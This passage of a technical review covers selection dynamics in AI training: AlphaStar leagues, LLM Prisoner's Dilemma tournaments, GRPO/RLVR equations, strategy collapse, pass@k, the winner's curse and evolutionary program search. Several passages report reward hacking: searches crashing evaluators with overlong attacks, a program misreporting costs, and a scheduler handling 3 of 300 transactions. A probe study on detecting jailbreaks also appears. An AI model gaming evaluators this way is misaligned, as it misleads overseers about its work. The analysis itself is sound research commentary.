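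However, human games supplied strategies that selection alone would probably not have found, and exploiters were not the main source of new ones. Elo was 149 without any human data and 1,540 with all of it. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, so random exploration rarely leads it to a good air strategy.

AlphaStar's full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It trained for 44 days and created almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The league's equilibrium gave little weight to older players, a sign that training had not cycled through the same strategies. But the human opponents didn't know whom they were playing, so the results don't show how AlphaStar would have done against people who could study it over repeated games.

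Later projects found that the league's structure alone was not enough. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used the same kinds of agents but generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and processed them at 1/30 of its rate. The agents kept getting stronger, but the league had little strategic variety within five days of training. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave its exploiters specific goals, which made them better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses. Its agent also won more than half of its repeated games against top human players, a kind of test missing from AlphaStar's evaluation.

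### Language models in an evolutionary tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into a population with well-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs for each move were the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, from 5 for a lone defector to 0 for a lone cooperator. After every move, the match had a fixed chance of ending, which the models knew. The main runs started with two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google Gemini model and an OpenAI model. All 24 copies played each other in each of five phases.

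A strategy's fitness F was its average score per move. Its number of copies in the next phase was

N′ = N · (F/F̄)²

rounded to the nearest whole number, where N is its current number of copies and F̄ is the average fitness of the strategies, counting each strategy once. A result below 0.5 meant extinction. The system then adjusted the total back to 24 by removing copies of the worst strategy or adding copies of the best. Squaring strengthens the selection pressure, so a strategy with half the average fitness keeps only a quarter of its copies.

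| Models | Chance of ending after each move | Final Gemini copies | Final OpenAI copies | Most common strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | none, all had 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer, with a random player re-added each phase | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and Generous Tit for Tat (4 each) |

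Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Tit for Tat copies the opponent's last move, and the generous version sometimes cooperates after a defection. The Bayesian player guesses which of four simple strategies it is facing and picks the best reply.

At 75%, three quarters of the matches last only one move, so the opening move decides most results. Gemini cooperated 2.2% of the time and OpenAI's model 95.7%. The OpenAI model was gone after two phases. By the fourth phase, only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which always opens with defection, were left. Selection had worked as designed, but the survivors were mostly earning 1 point per move from each other, when a population of cooperators would have earned 3.

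A final run began with four copies each of five strategies, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every move. The run finished with six copies of Gemini, six of the Bayesian player, five of Anthropic's Claude, three of OpenAI's model and none of the random player. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves.

Because language models nearly always survived, Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that they are highly competitive. The rounding rule weakens that evidence. Before the final adjustment, a strategy with two copies stays at two unless its fitness is at least 12% above average or more than 13% below it. With ten copies, a lead of 2.5% is enough to gain one. Rounding may therefore explain why nothing changed in one of the 25% runs, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a balance between cooperation and exploitation. Even the player that moved at random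 kept both its copies in the two 25% runs. Payne and Alloui-Cros also write that the older OpenAI model declined at 25%, but their table of results shows two copies in every phase.

The 75% result is much clearer, because the difference in behavior was large and the effect on the population was drastic. But each condition was run only once, and the models were small and have since been replaced. The tournament is better evidence of how a cooperative strategy can fail when repeat encounters are rare than of how current models would behave.

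### Checking progress against a fixed panel

If every strategy in a population improves equally, their scores against each other may not change. A fixed group of opponents gives a separate measure of progress. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) used such a group in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, with twelve copies of a language model that differed only in their instructions, or prompts. The copies negotiated over three items. Each copy's score was the value it secured as a share of the total value it placed on the items, or zero if there was no deal.

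Each prompt's fitness was its average score against five current rivals. Each of the 40 generations added two new prompts to the population and removed two, with weaker prompts more likely to be removed. A fixed panel of six starting prompts measured progress without affecting selection.

Even a rising panel score can be misleading. The starting prompts averaged about 0.65 against the panel and the best scored 0.771, so a system could raise the average to 0.771 just by deleting the others and copying the best. Chong and colleagues therefore counted a run as progress only if the final average was higher than 0.771. They compared three ways of making a new prompt from an existing one and a more successful rival:

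| Method | Final panel score | Runs above 0.771 | Mean gain of new prompt over the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add short rules summarizing the rival's replies | 0.850 | 3 of 3 | +0.028 |
| Add some of the rival's replies word for word | 0.835 | 3 of 3 | +0.011 |
| Rewrite the whole prompt with the rival's replies in view | 0.738 | 0 of 3 | −0.001 |

All three averages rose, so all three methods would have seemed to work by a lower standard. The rewritten prompts did not improve on the originals, and removing weak starting prompts is enough to explain the rise in their average. In separate tests, adding short rules clearly moved a prompt's behavior toward its rival's, while a full rewrite moved it much less than requested.

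Estimates of the best starting score, the bar to beat, ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 when based on the six matches in a single run. Pooling 54 matches per prompt across nine runs gave a more reliable estimate of 0.771.

The panel also can't show whether the population remains varied. At the end of each run of the two successful methods, between five and ten of the twelve prompts were copies of another prompt, compared with one to three under full rewriting. The experiment used one model and one task, with three runs per method, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

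A fixed panel shares some of Elo's limitations because it also reduces many matchups to one average. If every opponent on the panel plays rock, a population that switches from paper to scissors will appear to collapse, even though scissors beats paper. A panel therefore needs opponents with different strengths, and reporting the result against each one separately helps.

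## Competition between ways of reasoning inside one language model

In games and tournaments, every strategy was a separate program, network or prompt, so a designer could list the strategies and copy or delete individual ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the competing ways of answering a question are all stored in the parameters of one language model, so the designer has no such list.

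### One GRPO step

GRPO treats each prompt as a small contest between the model's own answers:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. The marker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. A training step raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage.

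If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when it is rare. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

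### The direction of learning

Rad and colleagues turn this step into an equation for p, the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. Suppose a single adjustable number z controls p through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer pushes z by its advantage times the slope of its log-probability, which is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. With f_w and f_r as the average advantages of wrong and right answers, the average push is

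p·f_w·(1 − p) − (1 − p)·f_r·p = p(1 − p)·(f_w − f_r)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This adds a second factor of p(1 − p), which is why the factor is squared in the replicator-style equation.

The gap between the two advantages depends on the marker. Let J be the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is then the gap in average reward, and dividing it by the standard deviation σ of the rewards gives the gap in average advantage. With η as the learning rate,

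dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The table compares three markers on a prompt that the model gets wrong half the time.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Change in p, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | −0.125 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | −0.088 |
| 80% | 85% | −0.05 | +0.008 |

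The second marker rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones, but the model still learns at about 70% of the full speed. The third marker rejects no more right answers than the second, but it slowly makes the model worse because it is slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one.

A marker can have this problem even when most of its verdicts are correct. If the model already answers correctly 90% of the time, the third marker judges 73.5% of its answers correctly, but training on those verdicts still pushes the model toward wrong answers.

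The equation also shows that how much the model learns from a prompt depends on how often it gets that prompt wrong. With a perfect marker, the model's answers change about 127 times more slowly on a prompt it gets wrong 99% of the time than on one it gets wrong half the time.

Many versions of GRPO add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting behavior. In the equation, this stops p from reaching 0 or 1. Instead, p settles below its starting level if J is positive and above it if J is negative. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a misleading marker but can't make the marker useful.

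### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's results as correct and flipped them at random to create each type of marker. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, and training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

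| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, but the size of the last fall is harder to explain. For a prompt that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that J = −0.1 will at first move the model three to eight times more slowly than J = 0.3 does, yet the fall was much larger than the gains. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero. That would have lowered J further.

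They also conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning, so any marker with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy. The experiment is consistent with this, but the runs were too short to test it. The slowdown can also be larger than J suggests. In the equation, reducing wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% takes about 12 times as long with the first table's J = 0.7 marker as with a perfect one, because false rejections add noise even when nearly every answer is right.

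At J = 0.3, rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas predict the opposite. The equation does fit the result at an earlier stage, when most answers are wrong. A marker that accepts no wrong answers then gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. At 12.8% accuracy, learning is about 2.3 times as fast with this marker as with the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers. The advantage reverses once the model is right more than half the time.

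The derivation assumes small steps and averages over many answers. In a real group of eight, chance also moves the weights, and this drift shrinks with the square root of the group size. The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can change its answers to another. Finally, the derivation assumes that the marker accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often. This is false for an exploit, which the marker accepts nearly every time even if J is high on average.

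### Winner-take-all among correct answers

A model may know several correct ways to solve a problem, and the marker gives them all the same reward. Under the plain replicator equation, strategies with equal fitness keep their relative shares. Under GRPO they don't. If yᵢ is the share of right answers that use way i, Rad and colleagues derive

dyᵢ/dt = κ · yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σⱼ yⱼ²)

Here κ is positive whenever J is. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 0.38, so the first share grows and the other two shrink. The way that was most probable at the start eventually ends up with the whole share, unless two were tied for most probable. Among wrong answers the sign is reversed, and their shares become more equal.

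As in Mishra's memory system, a way of reasoning that the model uses more often is also updated more often, and GRPO does not correct for this as EXP3 does. Rad and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes each step for moving far from the previous one. That version is the Hedge update with advantages as scores, and it preserves the relative shares of ways of reasoning that earn equal rewards.

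A complete takeover takes a very long time, because the competition between correct ways of reasoning slows down as wrong answers disappear. Suppose one wrong way produces 50% of all answers at the start, and two correct ways produce 60% and 40% of the right answers. According to the equations, the leading correct way produces 83% of the right answers by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and 93% when they reach 0.1%. These figures are the same for any positive J, because a poor marker slows the competition between correct ways and the decline of wrong answers equally.

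Under Hedge, extra time helps a better method overtake the leader, but it does not help here if the grader gives both methods the same score. A solution gets no credit for being clearer or more general. A method with zero probability can never gain any, and a very rare one is almost as badly off. If the model uses a method once in 10,000 answers, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers will contain it.

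### Strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that a loss of variety in a model's methods eventually reduces its accuracy. This need not happen, because a model that always uses the same correct method still gets the right answer. They trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five versions of RLVR, including two that penalized distance from the starting model. Accuracy typically rose for a while and then fell abruptly. It had also become harder to get different methods from the models by prompting for them.

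Their definition of a strategy does not refer to the content of an answer. For each answer i, they take the gradient Uᵢ, which gives the direction in which the parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. The coupling between two answers is

Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

If the coupling is positive, training on one answer also makes the other more likely. If it is negative, each suppresses the other. Two answers belong to the same strategy if their coupling is positive and they affect all the other answers in nearly the same way. (The full definition also compares their sets of similar answers, so that every answer belongs to exactly one strategy.)

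The concentration theorem concerns a single question. It states that after a short initial period, one strategy very probably holds almost all the probability and keeps it for about 1/η steps. The theorem requires the model's accuracy to stay strictly between 0 and 1 throughout. It also requires the learning rate to be far smaller than the limit on how much one step can change an answer's probability, and the length L of an answer in tokens to satisfy

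1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³

Answers of 1,000 tokens and a learning rate of one in a million would meet this last condition. A second theorem gives a minimum number of strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that training reduces the number below this minimum, at which point accuracy has to fall.

### Does the proof explain the fall?

The two theorems rely on incompatible estimates of how fast the model changes. In the proof of the first, concentration takes roughly 1/(η·L²) or log(1/η) steps, whichever is larger. For the values above, that is fewer than twenty steps, ignoring constants. The proof of the second assumes that the probability of any answer changes by only about η·L, or 0.1% of its value, over as many as 1,000 steps. If the first estimate is right, the second theorem does not apply to the model whose accuracy it is supposed to limit.

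The minimum number of strategies is also too low to cause the contradiction. For N questions and an accuracy of P, it is at most about 2·Nᴾ, counting strategies separately for each question. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so an accuracy of 50% would require about 11 strategies. A model with only one strategy per question already has 30. The minimum exceeds 30 only when accuracy is above about 80%, and none of the models that Huang and colleagues trained came close to that on the AIME.

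So the proof doesn't establish that concentration causes the fall. The fall and the loss of methods that came with it are observations that don't depend on the proof. Both could have a common cause, such as training steps that become unstable.

Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. With vᵢ as the gradient of answer i's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores, the index for a group is

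‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖²

The index is 1 when the answers pull in unrelated directions, and equals the number of answers when they all pull the same way. The alarm level is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level before training. In the GRPO example, the index passed this level early in training and rose sharply later, and then accuracy fell. The index is easy to compute, but it passes the alarm level so early that it gives little idea of when accuracy will fall.

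The link between these mathematical strategies and methods that a person would recognize is another weak point. To test it, Huang and colleagues collected one Qwen model's correct answers to mathematics problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the method in each. Answers with the same label were much more strongly coupled, on average, than answers with different labels. This is useful evidence, but answers that use the same method also share much of their wording, which could produce some of the coupling. The test also used a model that had not yet undergone RLVR, so it does not show that the labels still match the strategies late in training.

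### Mesh Learning

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called Mesh Learning. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short suggestions for each question, each naming a different method without giving any calculation. The model being trained then writes a separate group of answers for each suggestion. At test time, it gets no suggestions and proposes a method itself.

An extra term in the training objective keeps the methods in balance. It measures how much more likely each method's correct answers have become since training began, then slows the methods that have gained most and helps those that have gained least. If all the methods improve equally, the term has no effect.

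The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four attempts per question. The middle column shows the highest accuracy among the five standard RLVR methods on each test.

| Test | Before training | Best standard method | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.6% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 62.5% | 84.3% | 86.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 13.7% | 45.8% | 47.9% |

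The largest gain in the study, 13.4 points on AIME 2026, amounts to about four questions out of 30, and Huang and colleagues give no error bars for it. The other gains for this model are between 2 and 5 points, and those for Qwen2.5-7B are between 1.6 and 3.4 points. All the changes are in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single result.

For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the largest gain was 11.5 points on GPQA, from 23.0% to 34.5%. GPQA questions have four choices, so random guessing would get 25%. The starting score was below that, which suggests the model often failed to give an answer the marker could read. Part of the gain may come from fixing this.

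The suggestions alone were not enough. Adding them to ordinary GRPO left Qwen3-4B at 43.3% on AIME 2026, and adding them to other training methods often made the results worse. The balancing term therefore appears to be the important part. These results are better evidence than the theorems that keeping several methods is useful.

### What pass@k measures

If RLVR mostly moves probability between existing ways of answering, it may not give a model any new abilities. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If each answer has an independent chance s of being right,

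pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k with a large k measures whether the model can solve the problem at least once in many attempts.

Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at the easy one but worse at the hard one:

| Model | Chance on easy problem | Chance on hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
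|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61.3% |

The trained model is ahead for up to six attempts, and the original model is ahead from seven onward.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concludes that current RLVR mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve and seldom enlarges it, in mathematics and in other kinds of reasoning.

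### Lucky answers and longer training

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, RLVR improved results for every k. The objection is a good one where answers are easy to guess, but the new measure depends on a judge of the reasoning, who can also make mistakes.

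Another reply is that most training runs are too short or cover too little. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a study of prolonged training, as arguing that trained models can solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash* notes a related argument that the limit appears only in fields where the base model was already well trained. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by tracking how probability moves during training, and proposes that narrowing and expansion can happen at different stages.

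Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in the strictest sense no answer is new and all training is reweighting. But suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The base model would have solved it within 256 attempts only 0.3% of the time, so the ability would be new by pass@256 and, in practice, for most users.

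GRPO still learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to expanding reasoning capacity, because the problems that most require new reasoning produce no training signal. Success on easier problems may still help with harder ones, since the model uses the same parameters for both. The equation of Rad and colleagues omits this possibility, so its zero-probability barrier can't settle the dispute.

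### Problems gained and problems lost

The newest studies look at individual problems instead of the average, and they find both gains and losses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts as training continued. The model became able to solve some new problems, but it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even when its average pass@256 stays level or falls.

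Yuan and colleagues also sorted problems by how many of eight answers were right and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. Training only on the group with no right answers raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on groups with higher success rates could lower it, and the losses tended to grow with the success rate. Some of the problems with no right answers probably produced right answers in later attempts, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

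*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. RLVR left the model's internal features largely unchanged and mostly improved its results on easy problems. Training on hard problems enabled the model to solve new ones, but it forgot how to solve some easy ones. The model forgot little in fields outside the training data, so pass@k could rise there, while in heavily trained fields forgetting hid the gains. This difference could explain why earlier studies that used different tests reached opposite conclusions.

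*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also finds that training changes the model's final choice of output more than its internal processing. But this result concerns how the model represents arithmetic errors, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about reasoning in general.

The proposed remedies seem to conflict. Yuan and colleagues got their gains by training on the hardest problems, whereas *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) keeps the model close to its original behavior on problems that the base model rarely solves and trains normally on the rest. It does this because a small group of sampled answers can easily miss the rare correct one, and training on that group can then lower the correct answer's probability further. The two methods may prevent different losses. Training on the hardest problems avoids overtraining on easy ones, while the 2026 method keeps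 rare successes from disappearing as training on easy problems continues.

With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning also led the other training methods on Qwen3-4B by 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025. These leads were much larger than its lead in ordinary accuracy, as expected if it preserved several ways of solving a problem. The losses found by Yue and colleagues may therefore come partly from how GRPO distributes probability, which designers can change, and not only from a limit on what RLVR can teach.

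## Whether the winner is really better

Designers of a selection system usually report the strategy with the highest score, which, as with pass@k, is the best of many attempts. If chance affects the scores, the winner tends to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates its quality. This is the *winner's curse*, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in decision analysis in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse".

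### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose 100 strategies are equally good, and each test adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 100 such errors is on average 2.51 standard deviations above zero, so the winner looks about 5 points better than it is. With 10 strategies the average overestimate is 3.1 points, and with 1,000 it is 6.5. Testing more strategies therefore tends to raise the winner's score even when no strategy is better than the others.

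If the strategies do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. With τ² as the variance of true quality, σ² as the variance of the error in one test, and m as the number of tests per strategy, the best estimate of a strategy's true quality is

population average + [τ²/(τ² + σ²/m)] · (strategy's average score − population average)

The fraction in square brackets is the *shrinkage factor*, which is the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of the scores. The formula assumes that both true quality and error follow a bell curve. The table uses 100 strategies, with standard deviations of 1 point for true quality and 2 points for error.

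| Tests per strategy | Shrinkage factor | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

As each strategy is tested more, the winner's score falls on average, even though the system is choosing better strategies. Shrinking each score toward the average, more strongly when it comes from fewer tests, can also change which strategy is chosen. For example, a strategy that is 5 points above average after one test may have an expected real lead of 1 point, while one that is 2 points above average after 16 tests has an expected lead of 1.6. A designer who doesn't know the variances of real quality and test noise can test every strategy twice and use the correlation between the two sets of scores to estimate the shrinkage factor for a single test.

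Testing the winner again on held-out data gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, because the error in the new test played no part in its selection. Retesting several finalists is better, because the results can also improve the choice. With 200 tests and 100 strategies, testing each strategy twice yields a winner with a real lead of about 1.4 points. Testing each once and then giving the top ten another ten tests each yields a lead of about 1.9 points. The winner's average in the new tests is still about half a point too high, because the system used those scores to choose among the finalists. An unbiased final estimate requires another set of tests that is not used to make any choice.

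A search that stores old scores can also get stuck on a program that scored high by luck. Suppose the current best program has a true quality of 50 and a stored score of 55. A new program with a true quality of 53 replaces it only if the new program's score is at least 2 points too high, which happens 16% of the time. Retesting the current best program now and then would fix this.

The winner's curse doesn't apply to the score of a result that the evaluator can check exactly. If a program finds a valid circle packing, the packing is as good as its score, however lucky the program was. Luck does matter when someone cites the packing as evidence for a search method, because another run of the method may not find it.

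### Designing probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search began with an existing design, the attention probe, and tested about 2,500 variants. A variant's fitness depended on its errors on validation data, which are examples kept out of training.

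The best validation error dropped sharply early in the search for probe designs. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to "climbing randomness". A probe's performance varies with its random starting parameters, and the search favored designs that happened to start with good ones. To reduce this noise, they trained each design from several random starts before scoring it. They also tried simulating a simplified search to judge whether measurement noise justified using more computation for repeated training.

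Even so, the probes improved less on test data than the validation results suggested. Measured in the way the search itself weighted errors, the run closed about half the gap in test error between the original probe and a perfect one. The study later adopted different weights and retrained the probes on more varied data, with these results:

| Error on test data | Original attention probe | AlphaEvolve's final probe |
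|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 9.98% | 9.74% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% |

The largest improvement by far was on long prompts, while detection of known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training) became worse. The test was not fully independent, because the search was scored partly on long-prompt data that the rest of the study used only for testing. On public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, the evolved probe and an attention probe performed almost equally well. The gain is therefore probably real, but specific to the problem the search was designed to solve. A probe that the researchers designed by hand was just as good, beating AlphaEvolve's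 in 51% of resampled comparisons.

The same study measured how much it helps to choose by validation error. For each of ten combinations of probe design and scoring rule, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies from different random starts and picked the one with the lowest validation error. On average, its test error was 0.008 lower than the median copy's. Picking the copy with the lowest test error would have given a reduction of 0.021, but the winner's curse inflates that figure too. In one of the ten cases, the copy chosen on validation data did slightly worse than the median one.

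Repeated tests did not prevent reward hacking, in which a search exploits a flaw in its evaluator. In a separate project, AlphaEvolve rewrote the instructions for a model that generated test attacks. Some early versions produced attacks so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted a missing reply as a success. Averaging over more runs would have confirmed the high score. Kramár and colleagues changed the evaluator to count a missing reply as a failure, and they recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimize.

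### Rankings that depend on the number of runs

Luck also affects comparisons between search methods. Suppose one method's runs average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 52 with a standard deviation of 1. The second is better on a typical run, but the best of 40 runs is about 61 for the first and 54 for the second. If the results can be checked exactly, the first method has a real advantage for anyone who can do 40 runs.

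In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues found such reversals when they gave three methods 40 runs of 200 iterations on each task. Two of the methods, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, appeared earlier. The third, EvoX, also evolves its own search rules during a run. The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other task in the table is to plan how to broadcast data at low cost.

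| Method | Heilbronn, one run | Heilbronn, best of 40 | Broadcast, one run | Broadcast, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 3.039 | 3.498 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.931 | 3.388 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

EvoX moves from second to first on Heilbronn and from last to first on the broadcast task. The broadcast reversal is larger but less reliable, because a later audit found that the winning EvoX program had misreported its costs. The Heilbronn reversal is more reliable because the evaluator checks every answer, though EvoX leads by less than 1%.

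Some of the extra iterations also seemed to be wasted. On a transaction-scheduling task, AdaEvolve did best with 40 iterations per run instead of 200. We may not learn much about scheduling from this result, however, because AdaEvolve's best program was an exploit that it found early, which left nothing to improve.

### What a proposal costs

Program-search studies usually let each method propose the same number of candidate programs. *EvoX* (2026), for instance, defines its budget as a fixed number of evaluation steps. This comparison is fair only if the proposals use similar amounts of computation.

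Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, checked this with the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each of three methods on each of five tasks, all using the model gpt-5-mini. They also drew 8,000 independent samples per task. For each sample, the model wrote a program from the task description alone.

An evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, while a sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, one proposal used as many tokens as 5.7 samples. Most of the difference comes from the prompt, which contains the program being edited and some earlier programs, and grows during the run. Proposals also needed 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average, because some attempts failed and some calls were used to steer the method. Counting calls instead of proposals barely corrects for this difference, because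 calls also vary in length.

The methods also differ in how much computation they use per proposal. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as OpenEvolve, so an equal number of proposals gave AdaEvolve nearly twice the computation.

To compare methods at equal token use, Oved and colleagues plotted each run's best score against the number of tokens it had used. For each token total, they divided the tokens among k evolution runs, calculated the expected best score, and used the k that made it highest. Sampling got as many attempts as the same number of tokens allowed. Choosing k after seeing the results slightly favors evolution, because someone starting a new task wouldn't know the best k.

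The table gives evolution's score divided by sampling's, with the range across the three methods. The last column repeats the equal-token comparison with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5 for the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the others. The scores exclude the exploits described below.

| Task | Samples for the cost of one proposal | Equal proposals | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, another model |
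|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Data broadcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Server scheduling | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

When both used gpt-5-mini and the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. Evolution won by 23 to 28% on the other three, all on Heilbronn. Oved and colleagues think evolution does better on Heilbronn because repeated edits to a good program keep improving it, whereas on the other tasks a fresh sample is almost as good.

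### Three transactions out of 300

Before the audit, AdaEvolve had the largest advantage on transaction scheduling, where its best program scored about five times as high as sampling. That program was supposed to schedule 300 transactions, 100 in each of three workloads, and finish them as quickly as possible, but it scheduled only three transactions. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that every transaction appeared.

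When Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs from both evolution and sampling and counted only those that scheduled everything, AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. As in the earlier example of strategy D, selection treated the exploit like any other high-scoring program.

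A smaller study would probably have missed the three-transaction exploit. According to the companion paper by Oved and colleagues, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs used it, so a study with three runs would have had an 85% chance of including neither. A smaller study might still have ranked the methods wrongly in other ways. AdaEvolve's average run scored 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. But if both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, as the best one did, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

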